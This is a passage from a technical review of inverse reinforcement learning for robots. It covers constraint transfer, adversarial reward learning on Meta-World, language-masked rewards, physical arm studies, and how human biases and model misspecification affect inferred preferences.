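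Transferring a rule the other way, from an agile robot to a less agile one, does not make the second robot too cautious. Qadri and colleagues argue that a clumsy robot becomes too cautious with a rule from a moderately agile one, but the clumsy robot's tube contains the other robot's. Any behavior that keeps the clumsy robot out of its own tube forever also keeps it out of the smaller one, so the rule excludes nothing it could safely do. A home robot that learns from someone with slow reflexes may be needlessly careful, but a slow robot can learn from a nimble person as long as it plans with its own dynamics.

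Qadri and colleagues propose removing the dependence on dynamics by learning a constraint from each of several bodies and forbidding only what all of these constraints forbid. They haven't tested this yet.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which a learned constraint still leads to nearly optimal behaviour in a new environment. They also find a trade-off between how simple the inference is and how well it generalises. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* casts doubt on the simpler approach of ordinary IRL. If the reward can take any form, a reward learned in one environment doesn't generally carry over to all similar dynamics and all possible constraints.

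Some rules concern the order of events, such as washing hands before touching food. *ILCL* (2025) learns such rules and transfers them to new, randomly generated environments. It counts a whole run as a violation if any step breaks the rule, which suits an absolute ban better than an average does.

### Imagining the forbidden alternatives

To find out what is forbidden, a learner needs examples of higher-reward behaviour that the person avoided. Trying such behaviour on a real robot could be dangerous. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) generate the examples in a learned model instead, so the learner no longer has to know the dynamics.

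The learner first fits a dynamics model to the safe demonstrations. It then takes short segments of them, changes the actions slightly and uses the model to predict what would happen. If the predicted segment earns more reward than the original, including an estimate of later rewards, the learner treats it as forbidden. A neural network learns the constraint from these examples and from the requirement that the demonstrations be optimal under it.

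In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The main earlier method that learns from recorded data scored 0.43, although it also had recordings that could include unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robots, the new method committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than that method. For the ant robot with a blocked area, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps per 1,000, and the reward rose slightly.

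In all of these tests, the demonstrations for each robot came from a single task, so the tests don't show whether the learned rule would hold in another. The method also requires a known task reward, and the alternatives it generates are only as reliable as its dynamics model is away from the demonstrations, where the model has no data.

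## Do these methods work on robots with continuous states and actions?

Most of the methods so far need a list of states, such as the squares of a grid or the places in a kitchen. A robot arm has no such list, because the angles and speeds of its joints vary continuously. Dividing each joint's range into ten positions gives a seven-joint arm ten million states, and adding ten speeds per joint raises the number to 10¹⁴.

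Nobody can write down a policy as a table of that size, let alone compare all possible policies. Planning is also no longer quick, because on a robot arm it often means training a policy by trial and error, and the learner needs a new policy whenever its estimate of θ changes. Many early IRL methods trained the policy to completion after every update, which Glazer and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for deep reinforcement learning.

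The reward has to be a function of the continuous state. Researchers can choose features by hand, which risks leaving out something the person cares about, or they can let a neural network compute the reward from the raw state. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) points out that such networks need many demonstrations, because they fit accidental patterns when they have only a few.

A thousand 100-step demonstrations visit at most 100,000 of the 10¹⁴ cells. In the rest, the learned reward is a guess, and a policy that maximises it may lead the robot to cells where the guess is too high.

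### Which guarantees carry over

Several earlier guarantees still hold with continuous states and actions if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, because the calculations depend on a policy only through its feature expectations. This applies to the mistake bound of Amin and colleagues, the single best θ in the quadratic programme of Woodworth and colleagues, and the safety of mixing safe demonstrations.

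However, the mistake bound assumes a perfect planner. To see how much an imperfect one matters, suppose the learner's proposal falls short of the best policy for its guess c by up to η. After a mistake, the learner then knows that

$$(\theta+R)^\top\Delta>\epsilon,\qquad (c+R)^\top\Delta\le\eta,$$

where Δ is again the demonstrated feature vector minus the proposed one. Subtracting gives

$$(\theta-c)^\top\Delta>\epsilon-\eta.$$

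So the cut still keeps θ as long as η is smaller than ε, and the bound holds with ε − η in place of ε. With ten features, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the limit rises from 1,065 mistakes to 1,217, a small increase. But η isn't known for deep reinforcement learning. If the planner's shortfall exceeds ε, a cut can remove θ, and the algorithm would not detect this.

The results for unrestricted rewards are harder to apply to continuous states. In the halving search of Theorem 1, each demonstration would have to record a choice for infinitely many states, and the rank test of Rolland and colleagues would need a matrix with infinitely many rows. Apart from the identifiability results in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the evidence on rewards that a neural network computes from raw states is almost entirely experimental.

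### Learning a reward with a classifier

Adversarial IRL avoids planning from scratch after every update. It trains a policy and a classifier together, and the classifier tries to tell the person's steps from the policy's. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the classifier a particular form:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

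D is the estimated probability that a step came from the person. The learner already knows its own policy π, so only f has to be learned. The policy then trains on the reward

$$\log D-\log(1-D)=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

which is high for steps that look like the person's. The learner updates the classifier a little, then the policy a little, and repeats.

In the earlier kitchen example, the person chooses the low counter 88% of the time. Suppose the policy still chooses it half the time. The best possible classifier then gives the counter a reward of log(0.88/0.5), or 0.57, and the high shelf a reward of log(0.12/0.5), or −1.43, so the policy shifts towards the counter. Once the policy also chooses the counter 88% of the time, the best classifier does no better than chance, and both rewards are zero.

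The function f still contains information at that point. It is −0.13 for the counter and −2.13 for the shelf, so the counter is better by 2 for this person. In general, the ideal f is the logarithm of the person's policy, which equals the advantage of each action, or how much better the action is than what the person can expect from that state overall.

As a reward, the advantage has a drawback. It includes shaping, so it may be wrong under new dynamics. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned functions,

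$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

so that h can absorb the shaping. If the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the state transitions are varied enough, g recovers that reward up to a constant. On simulated continuous tasks, their method did about as well as plain imitation when nothing changed and much better when the dynamics did.

Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward can be correct under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. But a state-only reward g(s) cannot represent preferences about actions, such as a dislike of jerky movements.

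### Adding the known task reward

Adversarial IRL as Fu and colleagues designed it learns one reward for one task. Glazer and colleagues adapted it to the additive split by writing the known task reward into the classifier for each task t:

$$D_t=\frac{e^{f+R_t}}{e^{f+R_t}+\pi_t}.$$

Every task has its own policy πₜ, but all the classifiers share one f. Since Rₜ accounts for the goal, f only has to account for the rest of the behaviour. For example, if the recipe's known reward were 2 higher at the counter than at the shelf, f could be the same at both. If the known reward were equal at both, f would have to supply the whole difference of 2.

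The learner goes through the tasks in turn. In each one it

1. runs the current policy and collects its steps,
2. updates f ten times so that the classifier better separates these steps from the expert's, and
3. updates the policy 20 times on the reward Rₜ + f.

The policies use soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions that adds its own entropy bonus.

At first f is random, and adding random numbers to the task reward made the policies worse at their tasks. Glazer and colleagues dealt with this through a curriculum, in which f counts for more as the robot gets better at the task:

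$$\text{policy reward}=R_t+\frac{R_t}{R_{\max}}\,f.$$

If the task reward runs from 0 to 10, a step that earns 1 gets 10% of f, and a step that earns 8 gets 80%. The classifier still uses f in full, as do new agents trained on the finished f. These new agents therefore optimise a slightly different reward from the agent that trained alongside the classifier, which matters when interpreting the results.

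### The Meta-World experiments

They tested this on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as reaching for points, closing drawers and pressing buttons. Meta-World has only task rewards, so they invented two shared preferences. One is to move the end of the arm at a speed of 0.8, and the other is to keep the size of each action (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) at 3. Both penalties grow in proportion to how far the speed or action size is from its target. The "experts" were agents trained on the task reward plus the true preference.

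In the single-task experiment, the learner received 60,000 runs by an expert that reached for a point behind a wall. During training, the learner's policy picked up the right speed or action size. The researchers then trained a new agent from scratch on the task reward plus the finished f, with the same task and target point. The new agent completed the task but didn't acquire the preference. For speed, the correlation between f and the true preference was only 0.18. Retraining also failed to reproduce the preference in two other tasks.

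**One task with several targets.** Next, the learner saw five experts who did the same task with different targets, such as different positions of a drawer. The researchers repeated this for five tasks. The table shows how close new agents came to the preferred value, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Preference | New target in the same task | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
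| Action size | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.43 to 0.63 |

So the learned term carried over to new targets but not to new tasks, where it may have had no useful effect. In the final experiment, agents trained without any preference term reached about 0.40 for speed and 0.52 for action size, which is in the same range.

**Several tasks.** Finally, the learner saw experts in six tasks with five targets each, and the researchers used f to train agents on a task that it had never seen:

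| Agent in the unseen task | Speed | Task success | Action size | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with the true preference | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward and learned f | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Multi-task adversarial IRL | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

The learned term closed 76% of the gap to the expert for speed and 86% for action size. Its correlation with the truth was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size.

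The last row is a baseline that learned each task's whole reward without being given Rₜ. It did worse even though it also received expert demonstrations of the test task. This shows how much knowing the task reward helps, but the comparison is uneven because the baseline also had to learn the goal.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the variety of tasks, because the final experiment had 30 experts and the previous one had only five. A comparison with 30 experts on 30 targets of a single task would have been fairer.

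### What the classifier learns from one task

Glazer and colleagues say that using several tasks helps because it avoids task-specific behaviour and accidental correlations. Their formula makes it possible to describe the task-specific part more exactly.

Suppose the expert is soft-optimal for θ + Rₜ with a unit entropy bonus, and let Vₜ(s) be the value of state s to the expert in task t. The formula of Cao and colleagues then gives

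$$\log\pi_t^E(a\mid s)=\theta+R_t+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_t(s')]-V_t(s).$$

By the result of Fu and colleagues, everything in the exponent of an ideal classifier adds up to this logarithm. Here the exponent is f + Rₜ. The task reward cancels, which leaves

$$f=\theta+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_t(s')]-V_t(s).$$

So on a single task, even a perfect classifier learns θ plus a shaping term whose potential is the task's own value function, Vₜ. What it learns therefore still depends on the task's goal, which Rₜ was supposed to account for.

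The shaping term can easily be the larger part of f. Suppose an arm is reaching for a target on the left. Its present position is worth 5, and positions to the left and right are worth 6 and 4. With γ = 0.9, the shaping term adds 0.4 to the reward for a step left and subtracts 1.4 from the reward for a step right. A preference for a certain speed might be worth a tenth of that, so we would expect a low correlation between f and θ even if training had gone perfectly.

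Now add a second task with the target on the right, so that the values are reversed:

| Step | Shaping, target on the left | Shaping, target on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Stay | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right | −1.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

One f can't match both columns. If both tasks visit these states equally often, the best compromise is roughly the average, which has no pull towards either target. More generally, two tasks with the same dynamics can share an ideal f only if every state has the same value in both. If δ is the difference between the two value functions, the two formulas for f agree only if δ(s) = γE[δ(s′)] for every action. Because γ < 1, this can hold at the state where |δ| is largest only if δ is zero there, and therefore zero everywhere.

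The cancellation is incomplete whenever the tasks have something in common, as in the averaging methods for unknown task rewards. If most targets were on the left, some of the pull to the left would remain. The cancellation may also fail if the robot's observations include the target's position. A flexible network could then learn a separate shaping term for each target, so the classifiers wouldn't conflict.

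### Why the learned reward failed on its own task

Shaping can't explain why a new agent failed in the same task that f came from. Potential shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged under the same dynamics, so an ideal f should have worked there whatever its correlation with θ. It should even have worked unusually well, because f + Rₜ would equal the logarithm of the expert's policy, and an agent that considered only its next step would already copy the expert. For the same reason, shaping can't explain why f fails with a new goal under unchanged dynamics, but it may well do harm when a new task adds objects that move differently.

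The single-task classifier must therefore have been far from ideal. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found the same failure in other deep IRL methods on continuous control tasks. They attribute it to the shortcut that makes these methods computationally practical. Older methods trained a policy to completion on each new reward, which showed what behaviour that reward produced. Adversarial methods improve the policy only slightly between reward updates, so they never test how an agent trained from scratch on the final reward would behave.

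For example, suppose the policy moves at a speed of 0.79 and the expert at 0.8. The classifier can separate them with an f that rewards higher speed without any upper limit. When the policy overshoots to 0.81, the next update reverses f. The policy stays close to 0.8 because f keeps changing, but a new agent trained on any one version of f would end up much too fast or much too slow.

A related problem is that the classifier receives only skilled behaviour late in training, so the final f may score a new agent's clumsy early behaviour almost arbitrarily. The curriculum may also contribute, since it gave the original policy a weaker f than the new agent received.

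Sapora and colleagues made retraining work better with an ensemble of reward models, random resets of the policy and a more stable loss function. They then used evolution strategies, which improve a population of candidates by random variation and selection, to find a shaping term that speeds up retraining. Shaping can therefore be useful in a known environment, but it becomes a problem when it carries an old goal or old dynamics into a new task.

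Training on several tasks may have helped Glazer and colleagues in two ways. The tasks have different value functions that conflict with each other, and f also has to work with 30 policies at once, which probably differ in speed and skill. Retraining on one task with Sapora and colleagues' fixes would show how much the second effect matters, but Glazer and colleagues didn't try this.

Their results are still the clearest evidence that a neural network can separate a shared preference from known goals, though the conditions were favourable. The experts were simulated and followed the true preference closely. Both preferences concern only the arm's own motion, so they apply in the same way whether the arm is closing a drawer or pressing a button, unlike a preference for handling fragile objects gently. The learner was given the exact reward and weight for every task. It also had 10,000 runs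 per expert, while Woodworth and colleagues' exercise study had about forty sessions in total.

### Saying what matters

People won't demonstrate how to carry a cup 10,000 times, so Hwang and colleagues' method, Masked IRL, combines demonstrations with language. A Franka arm carries a mug across a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. The state is 19 numbers that describe where everything is and how the mug is tilted. Someone who guides the arm in a curve around the laptop may want to protect the laptop, or may want to keep the mug close to the person. A sentence such as "Stay away from the laptop" makes clear which they want.

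A large language model reads the sentence and marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant. During training, the learner adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and pays a penalty if the reward changes:

$$L_{\text{mask}}=\sum_{j\text{ irrelevant}}\big|r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\big|.$$

Here ℓ is the instruction and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise added to its j-th number. If moving the person changes the reward for "Stay away from the laptop" from 3.0 to 3.4, the penalty is 0.4. With a penalty, the demonstrations can outweigh a mistake by the language model. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but any mistake would then permanently delete information.

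For the simulated tests, Hwang and colleagues defined five features, each of which a person might like, dislike or ignore. This gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where the person ignores all five. The learner trained on 40 of them and then adapted to 30 new ones. The researchers measured how often its reward was higher for the better of two motions. To match Masked IRL, a method that used the same sentences without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average, and one that set numbers to zero needed up to 1.33 times as many.

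People also leave things out of their instructions, such as when someone just says "Stay away". A language model then compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests possible meanings. Across six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right one 76.4% of the time. On new preferences, Masked IRL with the clarified instructions picked the better motion 21.4% more often than the method without masks did with the vague ones.

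For the physical robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, covering 50 preferences in 12 arrangements of the objects. The evaluation then used the learned reward to choose the best motion from a recorded set. These choices lost 44.8% less of the true reward than those of the method without masks, or 59.4% less when the masks were perfect. That is a good result for ranking motions, but the experts were acting out assigned preferences, and this measure doesn't test whether the robot can plan its own motions.

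The setting is also the reverse of the one in Meta-World, because the task is always to deliver a mug and the preference changes. One could combine the two methods by using masks in Glazer and colleagues' classifier, which would stop f from depending on irrelevant objects. The masks wouldn't remove the shaping term, because it depends on the arm's position, which is relevant to nearly every preference about motion.

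### People teaching a real arm

Hand-made features look old-fashioned next to this, but they have made it possible to learn from ordinary people in seconds. Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, describe a Franka arm's motion by its height above the table, its distance from an obstacle, the side on which it passes, and its speed near the obstacle and away from it. The robot plans a motion, the person shows a better one by moving the arm, and the weights change by

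$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\big(\Phi(\text{demonstrated})-\Phi(\text{planned})\big),$$

where Φ is the sum of the features along the motion and α is a step size. The bracket is the same kind of difference that repeated IRL uses for its cuts. The robot's own objectives, which are a short path, no collisions and a safe speed, have fixed weights that the researchers tuned by hand.

Avaei and colleagues speed up planning, which would normally be the slow part, by searching only for the position of one middle waypoint. They use a standard formula to draw a smooth curve through it, and the robot then chooses how fast to travel along each section.

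Keeping the path and the speed separate avoids some odd tradeoffs. In a joint search, a reward for high speed would lead the robot to take a longer route, and a reward for being in a certain place would lead it to slow down there to collect the reward at more time steps. Separating them also makes teaching easier, since people can demonstrate a route without worrying about timing.

The researchers asked 14 people to teach the robot to carry tomatoes past an obstacle according to their own preferences. The participants taught it in one scenario, and it then planned for two others with different start, goal or obstacle positions. Most people were satisfied with the new plans without correcting them. On average, they spent 16.5 seconds physically guiding the arm. One participant needed three rounds of feedback because the robot didn't capture how high they wanted it to go.

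For a more objective test, the participants demonstrated three assigned path preferences. The robot learned from one scenario and planned motions for all three scenarios. The average distance between its motions and the participants' own was 14% to 20% of the distance from start to goal, compared with 23% to 39% for decoy motions designed to break one of the three preferences. The participants also clearly preferred the robot's motions.

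Beating decoys that are wrong by design is a weak test, and for two of the scenarios, half of the participants' results came from the one the robot had learned from. The researchers tested the speed preferences less. Planning the speeds could take three minutes, so in the free-choice part they used only the most common speed in each demonstration, and they left speed out of the assigned preferences. All three scenarios also have the same goal, moving tomatoes, so in Glazer and colleagues' terms this is transfer to new targets, not new tasks.

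*Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes another way to avoid choosing features by hand. In its study, people taught a JACO arm how they wanted it to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon. A neural network had compressed each complete motion into four numbers, and the system looked for preferences in terms of those numbers. Nobody had to specify features such as height or distance, but the four numbers may not correspond to anything a person could name.

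### Starting from a large pretrained model

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Such a model already has features for many objects and tasks, so it might also be able to transfer preferences between tasks.

The self-labelling method of *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* provides the strongest physical evidence so far. After labelling a new task's demonstrations, the robot practises following the preferences on command. The researchers taught a real UR5e arm to pass close to an obstacle or far from it while picking up objects, and tested this while it pushed a bowl. They also transferred direct and bank shots from air hockey to billiards:

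| New task | Followed the preference after ordinary fine-tuning | Followed the preference with self-labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a bowl | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Billiards | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Because there were two options each time, ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as ignoring the command. Both methods completed nearly all the tasks.

In simulation, the robot recognised the preference in a new task's demonstrations 96.4% of the time, and it followed commands in 83.8% of runs, compared with 59.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. The preference for grasp height transferred to the new task by itself, but ordinary fine-tuning then erased it. Before seeing any demonstrations of the new task, the robot followed 88% of commands and succeeded at the task 85% of the time. Fine-tuning without labels raised success to 95% but lowered preference following to 50%. Self-labelling gave 95% success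 and 90% following.

The method needs demonstrations of the new task that show both options, and the user has to say which one they want. It transfers the meaning of "grasp low" to the new task but does not determine which users prefer low grasps.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, infer preferences from comparisons instead of demonstrations. People watch two runs, name an aspect such as speed or carefulness, and say which run was better on it. One reward model learns to score a run on any named aspect, and the policy learns to produce runs with given scores. On four real tasks with a Franka arm, including folding shorts and setting a table, and two simulated tasks, their method beat ones that used a single overall judgement or a simple success signal by 38 percentage points.

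One of the simulated tasks resembles the problem of separating goals from preferences. The data contain fast runs to a left peg and slow runs to a right peg, and the robot must go to the right peg quickly. Torne and colleagues report that their policies can produce combinations that are missing from the data. But they learn the scores separately for each task, so nobody knows yet whether carefulness learned from setting a table would help with plating toast.

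Pretrained models can also infer a person's taste from examples. In *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* (Newman, 2024), a system called DegustaBot looks at how someone has arranged a table and proposes how they would arrange another set of objects. The thesis leaves use on a physical robot to future work. One of its simulations shows that the choice of features still matters. When people's preferences followed qualities such as colour, a learner that described objects by their qualities improved on both familiar and unseen objects, while one that treated each object as a separate item improved only on familiar ones.

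*LIBERO-PeRM*, which covers 312 simulated tasks and six vision-language-action models, is less encouraging about what these models do by default. The best model without special training completed every task that came with a preference about skills, such as picking up a mug by its handle, but scored only 25% for satisfying the preference, the score it would get if every run earned the lowest mark above zero. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the satisfaction score across all kinds of preferences rose to 82% in familiar layouts but was only 28% when the same tasks came with new layouts. It was also below 82% when both the task and the layout changed. For a fixed number of demonstrations, spreading them over more layouts helped more than recording additional runs in a few. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks without any preference also helped, which is close to showing the learner what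 the task alone looks like.

The benchmark also tests separation directly. The model received demonstrations that followed preference A and others that followed both A and B, then had to follow B alone. In the additive split, this means subtracting A, which takes the place of the known task reward. The model completed 37.5% of the tasks but satisfied B in none of them. When it had learned A and B separately and had to combine them, it succeeded in 25% of runs. Glazer and colleagues' classifier doesn't have to learn the subtraction, because the formula includes it.

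## What happens when people depart from the assumed model?

Most experts in the robot experiments were simulated agents that behaved just as the learner assumed. But people misjudge risks, form habits, can't do everything they would like to, and change their minds. A learner that doesn't allow for this usually still finds some θ that fits, and the robot then carries the error into every new task.

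### Slips and habits

IRL methods first used slack to allow for imperfect choices, and later mostly switched to noisy-choice models, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. These models assign large mistakes a lower probability than small ones. They include the soft-optimal policy and Boltzmann rationality, the model behind the error score in the exercise study.

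These models suit slips that happen independently of each other. In the kitchen example, where the shelf is worse than the counter by 2, one visit to the shelf favours the opposite preference by about 7 to 1, and later choices soon outweigh it. Errors from a habit add up instead. If the person goes to the shelf five times because the plates used to be there, those choices together favour the opposite preference by 22,000 to 1.

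Slack has the same weakness. If a habit shows up in ten tasks, the learner incurs ten penalties for treating it as a mistake but only one for including it in θ. More tasks therefore make the learner more likely to treat the habit as a preference.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A noisy-choice model can't distinguish underestimating the work from wanting to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can also do harm. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to a craving for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

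### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. Here are five explanations of someone who avoids the high shelf:

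| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses well, with occasional slips | A raised arm costs 2 |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed list of actions | Zero everywhere |
| Takes whatever pays most right now | 1 for each action the person in fact takes, 0 for the rest |
| Takes whatever pays least right now | −1 for each action the person in fact takes, 0 for the rest |
| Chooses badly, with occasional slips | A raised arm earns 2 |

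The first explanation looks the most sensible, but a bias towards simple explanations would not necessarily select it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three in the middle of the table need hardly any more, because a few lines of code can build them from a list of the person's actions.

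The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify every bias exactly. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is a conjecture, and the length of a program also depends on the programming language. But even if the conjecture is false, the last row of the table is a problem, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols in any ordinary language. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

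Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about which preferences are likely or which ways of pursuing them are reasonable. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People must share many of them, because they often agree about who is acting irrationally. A noisy-choice model makes a strong normative assumption by fixing the planner in advance.

### Do several tasks help?

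Armstrong and Mindermann warn that watching someone in more environments may not resolve the ambiguity. However, they don't assume the learner knows any task rewards, and knowing them helps with the last row of the table.

Suppose a person leaves the plates on the counter when the shelf is worth 1, and puts them on the shelf when it is worth 3. Someone who always picks the better option would do this if raising an arm had a value of θ = −2. Someone who always picks the worse option would do it only if θ + 1 were positive and θ + 3 were negative, which is impossible. The learner can therefore rule out the reversed explanation, as long as it assumes that the person plans in the same way in both tasks.

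If the task weights are unknown, as in ORIRL, the reversed explanation fits the demonstrations again, because one can reverse every weight k along with θ. Woodworth's assumption that patients generally want to meet a therapist's goals rules out that explanation, so ORIRL also relies on a normative assumption.

Knowing the task rewards doesn't help the learner correct a bias that acts like the same bonus or penalty in every task. If a person always behaves as if their reward were θ + b + R, the learner infers θ + b and cannot separate the two. For example, a healthy person may believe they have a 10% chance of dropping a plate when they reach for the shelf, but the real chance is 1%. If breaking a plate has a reward of −20 for them, they will act as if using the shelf had an expected reward of −2, though it is really −0.2. Their behavior will look the same as that of someone with a sore shoulder,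 and a robot that learns from them will avoid the shelf for no reason, even if it never drops plates.

A task with unbreakable plates would distinguish the two, because the fearful person would then use the shelf. More tasks therefore help if they change what the mistake depends on without changing the preference. Repeating similar tasks only strengthens the wrong conclusion.

### Learning the bias from data

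Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. Their learner used a neural network as the planner and assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They admit this is a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb in different tasks. To rule out the reversed explanation, one version of the learner first saw tasks with known rewards, and the other started from a network trained to imitate optimal behaviour.

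They tested both on simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged risks, and each type came with and without random slips. The table shows how much of the available reward an agent earned with the inferred reward, averaged over all 12 types:

| Method | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67% |
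| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 86% |
| Learn the planner from an arbitrary start | 3% |

The last row shows the result without a normative assumption. The successful versions also needed a lot of data. The version with known rewards trained on 7,000 complete policies, which nobody could collect from one person at home.

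The paper concludes that the neural planner's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98% of the available reward and the learned one earned 87%. But the exact planner lost this advantage when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational and made random slips, earning only 9%. Its average over all 12 types of demonstrator was 72%, so the learned planners did better overall.

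A bias can even help the learner infer preferences if the learner models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### When the model is slightly wrong

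No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies these errors for a learner with unlimited data. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality finds a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the person's best actions are always their most likely ones. If the reward must also rank every pair of policies correctly, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality or soft optimality can be wrong only about how consistent the person is.

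An estimate of the shared preference can produce the right optimal policies in one task but still be wrong for others. For example, penalties of 2 and 20 for raising an arm both keep a person away from an empty shelf, but if a task worth 4 requires raising an arm, the person will do it only under the smaller penalty.

A wrong guess about consistency is harmless in a single task because it only rescales the total reward, but it matters when the learner subtracts a known task reward from that total. Two tasks are enough to correct the guess. In the example with the plates, suppose the log-odds of using the shelf are −0.5 when its task reward is 1 and 0.5 when its task reward is 3. The log-odds rise by 1 while the reward rises by 2, so the consistency is 0.5. Dividing the log-odds by 0.5 gives total rewards of −1 and 1, and subtracting the task rewards gives θ = −2 in both tasks.

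Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are more serious, and none of the three models is robust to them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1, for opposite rewards. Any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated.

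In the earlier example with two rooms, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't determine whether the potential Φ of room B is 0 or 1,000. If the person's discount factor is really 0.89, shaping adds 0.01Φ to each round trip from room A. This is negligible if Φ is 1, but if Φ is 1,000 it comes to 10, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

The worst case therefore requires a reward with very large hidden terms. Such terms may be impossible if θ is a weighted sum of a few features with limited weights, and both papers note that restricting the reward can remove some of the negative results. This only helps if the true preference also satisfies the restriction.

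Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. This is less worrying for repeated IRL. Someone who likes the shelf by 0.01 uses it 50.25% of the time, and someone who dislikes it by 0.01 uses it 49.75% of the time. Confusing the two is a total failure on the scale because the scale doesn't measure how strong a preference is. But a robot that confuses them loses at most 0.02 per choice, measured in units of a known task reward.

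### Setting a limit on mistakes

Another approach is to assume a limit on how much reward a person loses through mistakes, but nothing about how they make them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several imperfect demonstrators who share a reward. The designer declares a limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

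They use one fixed environment, but the idea extends easily to one person with several known task rewards. For every task i and every policy π, θ has to satisfy

$$(\theta+R_i)^\top\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_i)\big)\le\epsilon_i,$$

where πᵢ is what the person did. In the first kitchen example, leaving plates on the counter and doing an overhead stretch placed the penalty for raising an arm between 1 and 3. If each choice may fall short by 0.3, the range widens to between 0.7 and 3.3. Each new task can narrow the range but can never widen it.

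Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that a nearly correct reward can be learned from demonstrators who are all far from optimal, if together they cover enough different behaviour. They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The true best policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a noisy-choice model, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, each demonstrator could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the noisy-choice model.

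These demonstrators all made different mistakes, so each could make up for what the others didn't know. Demonstrations from one person who makes the same mistake in every task lack this variety. The method also depends on the declared limits. If the true penalty is 0.5 and the person leaves the plates on the counter out of laziness, they lose 0.5, so a limit of 0.3 rules out the true penalty. When good limits aren't available, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking how well the learned reward performs.

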